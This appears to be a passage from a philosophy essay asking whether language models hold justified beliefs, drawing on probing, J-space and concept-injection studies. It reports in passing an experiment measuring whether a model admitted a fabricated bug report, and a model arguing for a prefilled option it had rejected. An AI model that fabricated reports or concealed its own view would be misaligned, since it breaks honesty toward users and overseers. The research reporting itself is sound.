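Evidence from outside games is mixed. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tried to talk models out of elementary truths without giving them evidence against them. In some conversations, a model accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after being led to agree that it and the user were friends and that friendship requires trust. Other models gave up 2 + 2 = 4 when pressed to apply their earlier concessions about certainty to arithmetic. Some models available in February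 2026 resisted pressure that had worked on models from October 2025, but they too sometimes gave way. Sokol and colleagues take this as evidence that the tested commitments were not core beliefs, which leaves open whether they were beliefs at all. Conversation doesn't alter a model's weights, so the information that Madrid is the capital presumably remained in place while the model denied it.

An observer may also be unable to tell whether a prompt has changed what a model believes or only what it says. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some prompts seem to have the first effect and others the second. They think it is difficult to attribute beliefs to current models, and that the facts may not always determine which attribution is right.

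Some philosophers would attribute beliefs on the basis of stable patterns in behaviour, regardless of the system's internals. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested a limited version of this idea. They had language models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. A simple statistical model fitted to each language model's choices correctly predicted 80.4% of new ones, so the choices were far from arbitrary. But when the language models named the attribute that had mattered most, they agreed with the statistical model only about 61% of the time. If the priorities behind the choices count as beliefs, a mentalist can admit them as justifiers even where the language model misreports them, but the misreporting gives an access internalist more reason to hesitate.

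Shanahan is more cautious about the word "belief". He once wrote that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a system trained for one purpose can track the truth as a means to that purpose, just as evolution favoured reproduction and still produced people who often track the truth. This is a good reply to a metaphysical denial that models have beliefs, but Shanahan (2024) explains in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that he never meant to make one. His point concerns when it is appropriate to use the word without qualification.

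On Shanahan's account, we ordinarily attribute beliefs to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result. A person asked whether a pot across the room is full of water can walk over, look inside and answer, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan is willing to say that a bare-bones model encodes knowledge, and to speak loosely of what a chatbot thinks, but he wouldn't say without caveats that either has beliefs. The caveats become less necessary as a system gains vision, web search and perhaps a robot body.

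If Shanahan is right, there may be no sharp answer to whether a chatbot's representation is a belief. This is awkward for mentalism, which relies on the distinction between mental states and other states to determine what can justify a belief. A mentalist could accept that the boundary is vague, as it may well be in simple animals, and that whether a system has any justification can therefore be vague too.

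### Knowledge that is missing from the answers

Decodable information and expressed belief come apart most clearly in experiments on hidden knowledge. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge of a fact by the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given way of scoring the candidate answers,

*K* = (number of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) ÷ (number of right–wrong pairs).

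They compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing the answer, or of saying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their internal score comes from a probe that reads the activations after the model has processed the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge if *K* is significantly higher on the internal score than on every external score.

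Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to mark them, and added the correct answer if it had not come up. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma model gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo Buses" a probability close to zero. There were two right candidates and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of a right answer and a wrong one. Ranking answers by the model's probability of producing them put the right answer first in three pairs, compared with five when the model was asked whether each answer was true and all eight when the probe was used.

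The internal score was on average 40% higher than the best external one across the three models. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Work on other tasks and larger models supports the same conclusion. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Both worked, but their predictions often differed. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) found distinct directions in models' activations for whether a maths problem is solvable and for whether the model will say that it is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95 to 98% of the facts it tested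 but fail to recall 26 to 34% of them when answering directly. The failures fell to 11 or 12% when the models could think first, which suggests that they can recall some of the missing facts with a little effort, as people can with a forgotten name.

However, much of the knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may be easy to recover from its outputs. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had been made invalid by a single change of meaning. The model answered "YES" every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time, even on logical structures absent from its training. But the difference between the model's own output scores for "YES" and "NO" was also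 higher for the valid one 89% of the time. The model answered "YES" to everything because its threshold for that answer was too low. Raising the threshold increased accuracy from 50% to 81% without looking inside the network.

Villuri and colleagues also found that the probe's advantage over the output scores nearly disappeared in an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. When models wrote their own answers instead of judging given ones, ten superficial features of the answer text predicted correctness as well as the probes did. The misplaced threshold can't explain the results in *Inside-Out*, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't use a threshold. Superficial features are a more serious concern for those results, since a probe might partly be learning what right answers tend to look like.

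Hidden knowledge does well on Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition for belief but poorly on their use condition, so the more thoroughly a piece of information is hidden, the weaker the case for calling it a belief. Failing to use it on one occasion doesn't settle the matter, because people also fail to recall things they believe. The case would be much weaker if no question or edit could make the information affect anything the model did. The Gemma probe was also given "Volvo Buses" as a candidate answer, so its success shows at most that the model's activations distinguish the right answer once someone supplies it, which is closer to recognising a name on a list than to remembering it.

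The same example shows that a model's confidence is hard to determine. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe three common ways to measure it: asking the model for a number, counting how often it repeats an answer, and reading the probability it gives to "True". Gemma almost never produced "Volvo Buses", but gave a 98% probability that it was a correct answer, the same as for "BMW Group". Keeling and Street think that models plausibly have degrees of confidence, though the evidence is inconclusive, and that current methods may fail to measure them even if they exist. This matters because, under mentalism, both whether a belief is justified and how strongly it is justified depend on the believer's mental states.

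### Stored beliefs and forgotten evidence

Information in the weights raises a different problem, because at most moments the network is not processing it. The same is true of nearly everything a person knows. In 1999, Alvin Goldman used this fact to argue against internalism. If only conscious states can justify beliefs, he argued, then nearly all your stored beliefs are unjustified, because no current experience or conscious premise supports a belief you are not thinking about.

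Feldman and Conee give internalists two ways to explain how stored beliefs are justified. Internalists can hold that, strictly speaking, only current conscious evidence justifies beliefs, so few are justified at any moment. Stored beliefs can still be justified in a secondary sense if you have reasons for them in memory. Alternatively, internalists can let stored memories and beliefs justify other stored beliefs directly.

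Goldman objects that being disposed to have conscious evidence is not enough to justify a belief. A train passenger who has just woken up and hasn't opened his eyes would get excellent evidence about the landscape by opening them, but he isn't yet justified in believing anything about it. Feldman and Conee reply that the passenger has only the potential to acquire evidence, whereas a person with a memory already has it.

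Their distinction helps us decide which information in a model's weights could count as a dispositional belief, although they don't discuss models. When someone asks for the capital of Texas, the prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the weights must supply it. In this respect the model is more like someone with a memory than like the passenger. But not everything a model would say is stored. It may have stored that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas without having stored that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It is then disposed to form that last belief, if it has beliefs, but doesn't already have it. The answer to a sum it has never seen is a clearer example.

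Goldman's other problem is forgotten evidence, as in the case of the person who no longer knows how she learned Lincoln's home state. In his example, Sally read in the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for you, and has irretrievably forgotten where she read it. An externalist can say that the reliable source justifies her belief, but an internalist has to find something in her present mind that justifies it.

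An internalist who accepts only conscious justifiers can appeal to the vividness of Sally's recollection and her feeling of confidence. One who also accepts stored justifiers can add that she probably remembers other things about the benefits of vegetables, and that she has reason to trust her memory. Feldman and Conee doubt that her belief would be justified without any of this.

In Goldman's revised case, Sally's only source was an unreliable tabloid, which she has also forgotten. He concludes that her belief is not justified, since she surely doesn't know that broccoli is healthy. Feldman and Conee agree that she doesn't know, but they say her belief is justified and true only by luck. They ask us to suppose that she also believes peas are healthy, which she read in the *Times*. The two beliefs are on a par from her present point of view, so it would be unreasonable to give up one and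 keep the other. It may seem odd that forgetting a bad source can improve a belief's standing, but they explain that Sally has lost a reason she used to have to distrust the belief.

A language model is often in Sally's position. After training, it may be able to say that broccoli is healthy but have no record of which texts led to this or whether they were good. If Feldman and Conee are right about Sally, the missing source doesn't by itself prevent the model from having justification, and two facts could be equally justified for it even if one came from a good source and the other from a bad one. Sally had a chance to judge the article she read, whereas the training algorithm adjusted the model's weights. This difference matters to someone who thinks a belief inherits its justification from the moment it was formed, but not to Feldman and Conee, who consider only the believer's present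 state.

It is harder to say what a model has in place of Sally's supporting evidence. It may not have a feeling of confidence, and a high output probability is not obviously a feeling. It probably has a good deal of stored information about vegetables, but it is less clear whether it has reason to trust its memory. Its training text may well include warnings that language models make things up, and if it has stored these and can apply them to itself, they count against trusting what it recalls. On the mentalist view, then, an accurate memory is not enough for a model to have justification, because what else it has stored about its memory also matters.

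### Does a justifier have to be conscious?

If only conscious states justify, neither a model's stored information nor its unconscious processing can do so. Smithies defends a broader view in *The Epistemic Role of Consciousness* (2019), on which stored beliefs can also justify, but only because they are disposed to produce conscious judgements. Your belief that Washington is the capital of the United States qualifies because you consciously judge that it is when the subject comes up, while information that merely steers your behaviour does not qualify.

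One argument for this view comes from blindsight. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in an area of their visual field, but can guess what is there much better than chance. Their brains clearly have information about an object in that area, but this information doesn't seem to justify them in believing that the object is there. Smithies says this is because they don't consciously see it.

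The main alternative is functionalist mentalism. Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of its role, meaning what causes it and what it does in combination with other states. On this view, a state with the role of a belief is a belief, whether neurons or computer chips produce it and whether or not it is conscious. A functionalist can also explain blindsight. The patients rarely act on the information unless someone asks them to guess, and they don't reason from it freely, so it doesn't have the role of ordinary seeing. Qwen3-0.6B was somewhat similar when it answered "YES" to everything while its output scores separated good arguments from bad.

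To decide between the two views, we need a case in which a state has the full functional role but isn't conscious. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a patient whose blindsight guesses come to him unprompted, so that he finds himself believing that there is an X on his left. Smithies's view implies that the patient has no visual justification for this belief, while a functionalist may say that he does. The patient resembles Norman the clairvoyant, and many people will have the intuition that he needs a further reason to trust what comes to him. But this intuition may only show that he needs background evidence that his guesses are reliable, which a functionalist can accept.

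M doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves open whether a conscious person and an unconscious system with the same functional organisation would be mentally alike. Smithies thinks they differ in the way that matters most. His view has the uncomfortable result that two systems could draw the same careful conclusions from the same information, and only one would have any justification for them. Functionalists avoid this result, but they have to explain why simple devices with internal states that guide their behaviour don't have justified beliefs too. They also have to specify which roles belong to a whole believer and which only to one of its parts.

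If justifiers must be conscious now, a language model's weights don't qualify, and the "Texas" activations qualify only if they are part of a conscious experience. Decoding and editing experiments don't test whether they are. On Smithies's broader view, the weights could hold justifying beliefs, but only in a system capable of conscious judgement. If no current model is conscious, none has any justification on either view, however well it reasons.

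Experiments of this kind are directly relevant for a functionalist. The "Texas" representation at the "Dallas" token is a fairly good candidate for a mental state, because the model computes its answer from it. Gemma's information about the Volvo B58 is a weaker candidate. Information in the weights could qualify if it reliably guides what the model says and does across many tasks. The least certain part of the functionalist case is whether a model's dispositions to act are stable enough for belief.

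## Which internal representations a model can put into words

An access internalist wants to know which of a model's states are available to the model itself, and not just to a researcher with a probe. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Claude models that Anthropic published in July 2026, is probably the most direct attempt to find out. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues looked for verbalizable representations, which are internal representations that a model is disposed to put into words when the occasion arises.

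Gurnee and colleagues took the idea from research on human consciousness. A mental state is access conscious if it is available for use in reasoning and for the direct control of action and speech. When you recognise a friend, for example, you can say who it is, but not how your visual system worked it out from the contours of the face. Access consciousness is a purely functional notion, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether it brings subjective experience. According to global workspace theory, one account of how access consciousness works, many specialised systems in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and a piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues investigate whether a language model has a small set of representations that play a similar role.

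### The Jacobian lens

The study's main tool is the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation disposes the model to say. (The lens that Zahedi and colleagues used on the Dallas question is based on the same idea.) A tiny change to one token's vector after layer *n* shifts that token's vector at the top of the network and, through attention, the top vectors of later tokens. If the change is small enough, these shifts are proportional to it. For example, if raising the fifth number in the vector by 0.01 raises the twelfth number in a top vector by 0.03, the ratio is 3. The Jacobian is the table of all such ratios, written ∂*h*(top, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*n*, *t*), where *t* is the token whose vector is changed and *t*′ is the token where the effect is measured.

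A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general disposition to mention something and the use it is making of it in that prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a pattern for "spider" makes "8" more likely, and in a story it might make "web" more likely. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over many positions and over a thousand prompts resembling the model's training text:

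*J*(*n*) = average of ∂*h*(top, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*n*, *t*) over all *t*, all *t*′ ≥ *t* and all prompts.

The condition *t*′ ≥ *t* means that the average includes effects on what the model says later as well as on the very next word. The result is one table of numbers for each layer. To read an activation *h*, a researcher multiplies it by the table for its layer and then applies the model's usual final steps:

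lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*n*) *h*)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector, *W* is the matrix that scores every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Sorting these numbers gives a ranked list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

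Multiplying *W* by *J*(*n*) also gives each token a direction in activation space, called its lens vector. The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combinations of lens vectors can typically produce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that can be built by adding positive multiples of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25. Any activation can then be split into the nearest such combination, called its J-space component, and a remainder. The J-space component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations, a measure of how much they differ from one occasion to another.

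The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and they mainly predict the next token in the last few layers. The experiments therefore focus on the layers in between.

### Changing what the model reports

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced the "Soccer" lens vector with an equal amount of the "Rugby" vector and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered "Rugby". Similar swaps worked reliably across 14 categories, including countries and animals.

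This is fairly weak evidence about what the model had in mind, since a state just before the word "Soccer" may only be preparation to say it. It also doesn't show that reports depend especially on the J-space, because a pattern outside it might have changed the answer just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this concept vector into a J-space component, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6 to 7% of the variance.

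The researchers then repeated the naming experiment with every change the same size. They counted a swap as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely answers. Pure lens vectors succeeded in 88% of trials, the J-space components in 59% and the remainders in 5%. The remainders' few successes seem to have depended on the J-space too. A change outside the J-space could have led later layers to write the new concept into it, and when the researchers held the relevant J-space values at what they would have been without the change, the remainders' success rate fell to zero. They found a similar contrast when they injected concepts and asked the model whether it detected a thought.

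Some of this contrast follows from how the J-space is defined, because the lens picks out directions that tend to affect the model's words. The size of the contrast is still informative, because the remainder held over 90% of the variance and could also have affected the report. But a pattern's share of the variance doesn't measure how much information the model gets from it, so these figures don't show that the model can't report 93% of what it knows about a concept.

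### Unspoken steps in reasoning

The definition of the lens gives less reason to expect the J-space to contain the unspoken steps a model takes to reach its answer. But when Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", "spider" appears in the lens along the way. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer became "6". Across 50 questions like this, such swaps produced the intended new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

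Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model represented the spider first and worked out the number of legs from it. If the "spider" vector had instead contained a trace of "8", the animal swap would have changed the answer directly, and both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The researchers also built representations of the unspoken steps without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the same thing in different ways. Swapping the J-space components of these representations changed the answer to 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainders changed the answer to 28%, but to only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed. This is better evidence than the sport experiment because the researchers chose the representations based on what they stood for,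 not how they affected speech.

A representation that works as a belief should be useful for more than one task. Gurnee and colleagues tested something close to this by replacing a model's pattern for "France" with its pattern for "China" while it answered prompts about the country's capital, language and continent. The same swap produced the right answer for China on all three. Such swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, never with number words at the standard strength, and in 76 of 192 trials across all categories. Failures were more common when the original word was only weakly present in the lens. The model may represent small numbers outside the J-space, or in a form the lens misses. The country results still suggest a more flexible role than Othello-GPT's board representation was shown to have. But a pattern for France, like the pattern for Texas, represents a concept, not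 yet a belief about France.

Another experiment tested whether changing what a model would say about a situation also changes how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on reflections based on ethical principles. They didn't ask it to reflect during testing. On a test of whether the model would admit that an earlier bug report was fabricated, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant open admission and 1 meant presenting the fabrication as real. Removing lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the model without this training. So in this case, representations connected with what the model would say if asked to reflect also guided its actions when it wasn't asked to reflect.

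### Information that bypasses the J-space

A model can also use information that it isn't poised to report. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear anywhere in the lens. When they asked which part of speech would come next, adjective-related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage, and the model answered "adjective". The model got the grammar right both times, but the word "adjective" entered its J-space only when they asked for the part of speech.

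The researchers found the same pattern with verb tense, dialect and tone. In a related test, they removed the J-space component from a probe for tense. A past-tense sentence still activated the probe strongly, but "past" remained far down the lens's list. The word's low rank therefore did not mean that the model had failed to represent the tense.

In another experiment, the name of a property was in the J-space, but some tasks didn't depend on it. The model read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it, continuing the passage or looking for a sentence in another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" made the model call the language French and name Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the passage, and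 across eight passages the swap had little effect on either task.

This matters for the distinction between having a reason and believing something on the basis of it. The representation "Spanish" was available to report while the model continued the passage, but it didn't cause the model to continue in Spanish. If the model had explained its choice of words by saying "because the passage is in Spanish", it would have described the passage correctly without identifying the representation that caused that choice.

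The researchers then removed the strongest J-space contents, except for words the model was about to say. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-step factual questions almost to zero, but it barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Accuracy on maths problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that writing a step down reduces the need to hold it in the J-space.

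### Limits and outside commentary

Each lens vector stands for a single token, so the lens has difficulty with concepts that take several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up only as the fragment "black". The researchers built a second tool, the template lens, from activations recorded just before a chosen word would naturally come next. It can read longer words, but it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the steps leading to it.

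The lens also describes the average effect of small changes, while an activation's real effects can depend on context and need not be proportional to its size. A model might be able to report something in a way that this average misses. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in early layers may be a failure of the lens rather than a lack of reportable content. So a word's absence from the J-space is good evidence that it isn't poised for report in the way the lens measures, but it doesn't prove that the model couldn't report it.

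The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness and argues that the study's controls can't answer this objection, because the whole study is built on the J-space. It also says the study seems unlikely ever to be peer reviewed. The unfalsifiability objection has some force against inferring consciousness from verbalizability, particularly because the lens picks out representations by their effects on words. It is weaker against the claim that some representations are more available for report than others, since the experiments comparing J-space components with remainders could have come out differently.

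In a test that didn't use the lens, the researchers gave the model a blend of two country names as a single token. Activations in early layers changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but about a third of the way through the network they began to settle on one country or the other. Words in the lens stop looking like noise at roughly the same depth, so this boundary is probably not just an artefact of the method. The result doesn't show that the model can report everything represented beyond the boundary.

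Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the study. According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they include the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the version of global workspace theory that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they discussed the study with one of its authors over several rounds while it was still changing, partly in response to their questions. The work therefore received some expert scrutiny before publication, though Anthropic chose the reviewers.

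Zvi reports in *No Space Like J-Space* Dehaene's point that the 25 or so lens vectors active at a time may amount to only about six distinct concepts, because their meanings overlap. Similarly, when Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words in one of the study's experiments, only about six of them were present in the lens at any one time, and only one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared early on, including ones the model hadn't read yet, presumably because it was representing the category. If justifiers had to be in the J-space all at once, a model could have only a few unrelated pieces of evidence at a time. But attention lets the network go back to representations at earlier tokens, so this may restrict a model less than it would a person.

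The study used Anthropic's own models, whose weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them. The researchers have released code for applying the lens to other models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Zahedi and colleagues' swaps between American states in Gemma also support the claim about unspoken steps in reasoning. But the swaps don't test the claim that matters more for access internalism, which is that the rest of an activation is unavailable for report.

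### Reportable content and awareness

If justifiers must be in the believer's awareness at the time, the experiments on grammar suggest that some of the information behind a model's answers doesn't qualify. The model is like a fluent speaker who puts an adjective in the right place without thinking about parts of speech. If the believer only has to be able to become aware of a justifier, the information might qualify, since a question is enough to bring the word "adjective" into the J-space.

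The model probably had the grammatical information without being asked about it, since its choice of next word respected the grammar either way. But the question brought a new representation, the word "adjective", into the J-space. The model may therefore have gained access to a fact about the passage without gaining access to the earlier state that guided its choice of word.

A model that is poised to say "Texas" is poised to mention a place, not one of its own internal states. Similarly, a driver who says "that car is braking" is talking about the car, not her visual experience. Awareness of a state as one's own seems to require a further representation of being in that state. Gurnee and colleagues note that words such as "thinking" and "focused" sometimes, but not usually, appear in the lens alongside words for what the model is thinking about.

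In their most suggestive example, they told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about a named thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied an unrelated sentence. The forbidden concept usually appeared in the lens anyway. Words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials, and "damn" in 82%. In the version of the model before it was trained to act as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither the "fail" words nor "damn" appeared when the models were told to think about the concept. This looks like a model registering a failure to control its own thoughts, but the researchers call that interpretation speculative, because the words might be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure.

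A word's presence in the J-space also doesn't show that the model accepts what the word suggests. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens, but the output of a probe for the code's actual language, with its J-space component removed, barely changed. Imagining rain gives you no reason to take an umbrella, and a reportable representation of Python likewise gives the model no reason to believe that the code is Python.

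Even a belief that the model could report might not be available to it as evidence. In the Dallas example, the model could be poised to say both "Texas" and "Austin" without representing that the first supports the second. The lens can't show whether the model represents this support, because it lists words and not the relations between them. A failure to represent it would matter to Egeland and Smithies, but not to Alston.

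A model also doesn't always say what it is poised to say. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its answer with the option it had previously rejected. The word "BUT" became much more prominent in the lens than when they started the answer with the option it preferred. Yet in 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had been given, without voicing any objection. A model's failure to mention a consideration is therefore weak evidence that the consideration was unavailable to it.

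## Whether models detect and describe their own internal states

A model can also describe states it isn't in. Its training text is full of people talking about their thoughts, so it can produce similar talk whether or not anything inside it matches. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. An access internalist therefore needs to distinguish reports that draw on an internal state from reports that only sound right, and researchers disagree about how to separate the two.

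### Rival definitions of introspection

Comșa and Shanahan set a low bar. On their definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The account of the elephant poem fails because it is most likely an imitation of how human writers talk. Their example of a success concerns the model's sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. If *z*(*i*) is the score the network gives to token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the program picks that token with probability

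*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)/*T*) ÷ Σ exp(*z*(*j*)/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. With only two possible tokens and scores of 2 and 1, the program would pick the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and 66% of the time at 1.5.

When asked to estimate its temperature, Gemini 1.0 Pro usually denied having one. When Comșa and Shanahan told it that it did, it correctly guessed "relatively low" at 0.5 but gave no accurate answer at 1.5. Getting only the low setting right isn't impressive, since a model that always guessed "low" would do the same. A model can do better by judging from text it has already written, which tends to be odder and more error-prone at high temperatures. The temperature then affects the guess through the text, so an accurate guess counts as introspection on this definition.

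In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues argue that introspection must give information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is open to a third party with no special knowledge of the situation. They object that the temperature guess fails this test, because a stranger could draw the same conclusion just as reliably from the model's output, with no more computation.

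Access internalists have reason to side with Song and colleagues. Someone who notices that her handwriting has become untidy and concludes that she is tired has learned something true about herself, but not by reflection. Temperature is also an odd thing to introspect on, because the program applies it after the network has computed its scores. It isn't one of the network's activations, and the text is the only evidence of it available to the network.

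Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's description of its own state:

- Accuracy. The description must be true.
- Grounding. The description must depend causally on the state, so that it would change if the state did. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer only because training taught it to say so doesn't meet this criterion.
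- Internality. The state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already written. The temperature guess fails here too.
- Metacognitive representation. The model must represent the fact that it is in the state, and not just turn the state into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a network so that it is driven to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then give in to the impulse and add "love". Nothing in the model need have registered its own state before the sentence was complete.

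Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tests for the fourth criterion indirectly by asking the model whether it notices an unexpected thought. An impulse to say "love" doesn't by itself produce the answer "yes", so a model that answers correctly must have taken some further step. He doesn't claim to have demonstrated the criterion directly.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Some of the earlier evidence for privileged access concerns what a model would do rather than what state it is in. For *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts, and fine-tuned other models on the same behaviour to predict the first models' responses. Each model predicted itself better than an outside model did. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models were drawing on information that an outsider couldn't see.

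*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested whether models can introspect about grammar. A model that assigns a higher probability to "The keys are here" than to "The keys is here" arguably knows which one is grammatical. If it also answers by introspection when asked directly, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. The study found no such advantage. A model's answers matched another model's probabilities better when the two models were more alike, and they matched its own no better than expected given that a model is most similar to itself.

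Even a real advantage in self-prediction might not involve awareness of an internal state. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could predict its response by simulating its own processing. You can predict what you would order at a restaurant by imagining the menu and seeing what appeals to you, without examining your preferences. Lindsey suggests calling this ability "self-modelling" and reserving "introspection" for access to one's own internal states.

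### Injected concepts

Controlling a state makes it easier to tell whether a report depends on it. Lindsey did this with concept injection. He used the same subtraction as Gurnee and colleagues to get a pattern for a concept, such as bread, from "Tell me about" prompts. He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

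A trial counted as a success if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the thought before using the word for it. The last condition matters because a model that had already written the word could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the injection strength and layer that worked best. That layer was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect one.

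Lindsey tested two less interesting explanations. The injection might make the model say "yes" to everything, but it didn't say "yes" to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". Or the model might claim to detect a thought because that let it talk about the concept it was being pushed towards. He therefore tried a version in which the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

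Success depended heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of trials in which Opus 4.1 said yes from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. In one failed trial of the main experiment, an injection of "ocean" affected what the model wrote even though the model didn't report it. The model denied detecting a thought, then remarked that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, the experiment verified only the detection and the name of the concept. The model often added that the thought felt intrusive or artificial, which it may have made up.

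Lindsey tested how a model judges its own intentions. He showed it a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and prefilled its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. But if he injected the activation pattern for "bread" while the model processed the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation for it. Patterns for unrelated words were less effective, and injecting the "bread" pattern after the answer had no similar effect.

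The model therefore seems to judge whether it meant to say a word partly from its activations before it produced the word. Rereading the conversation could not explain the result, because the text was the same with and without the injection. This test worked best at a layer just over halfway through the network, where the model detected injected thoughts less well. Lindsey infers that models have several narrow mechanisms for different introspective tasks rather than one general faculty.

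### Detecting without identifying

Lindsey required a model both to notice an injection and to name the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that these are separate abilities. They injected 821 concepts into two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 3.6 to 53.9% of its coherent responses but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. Neither model claimed to detect anything in trials without an injection, of which there were 30 for one model and 50 for the other.

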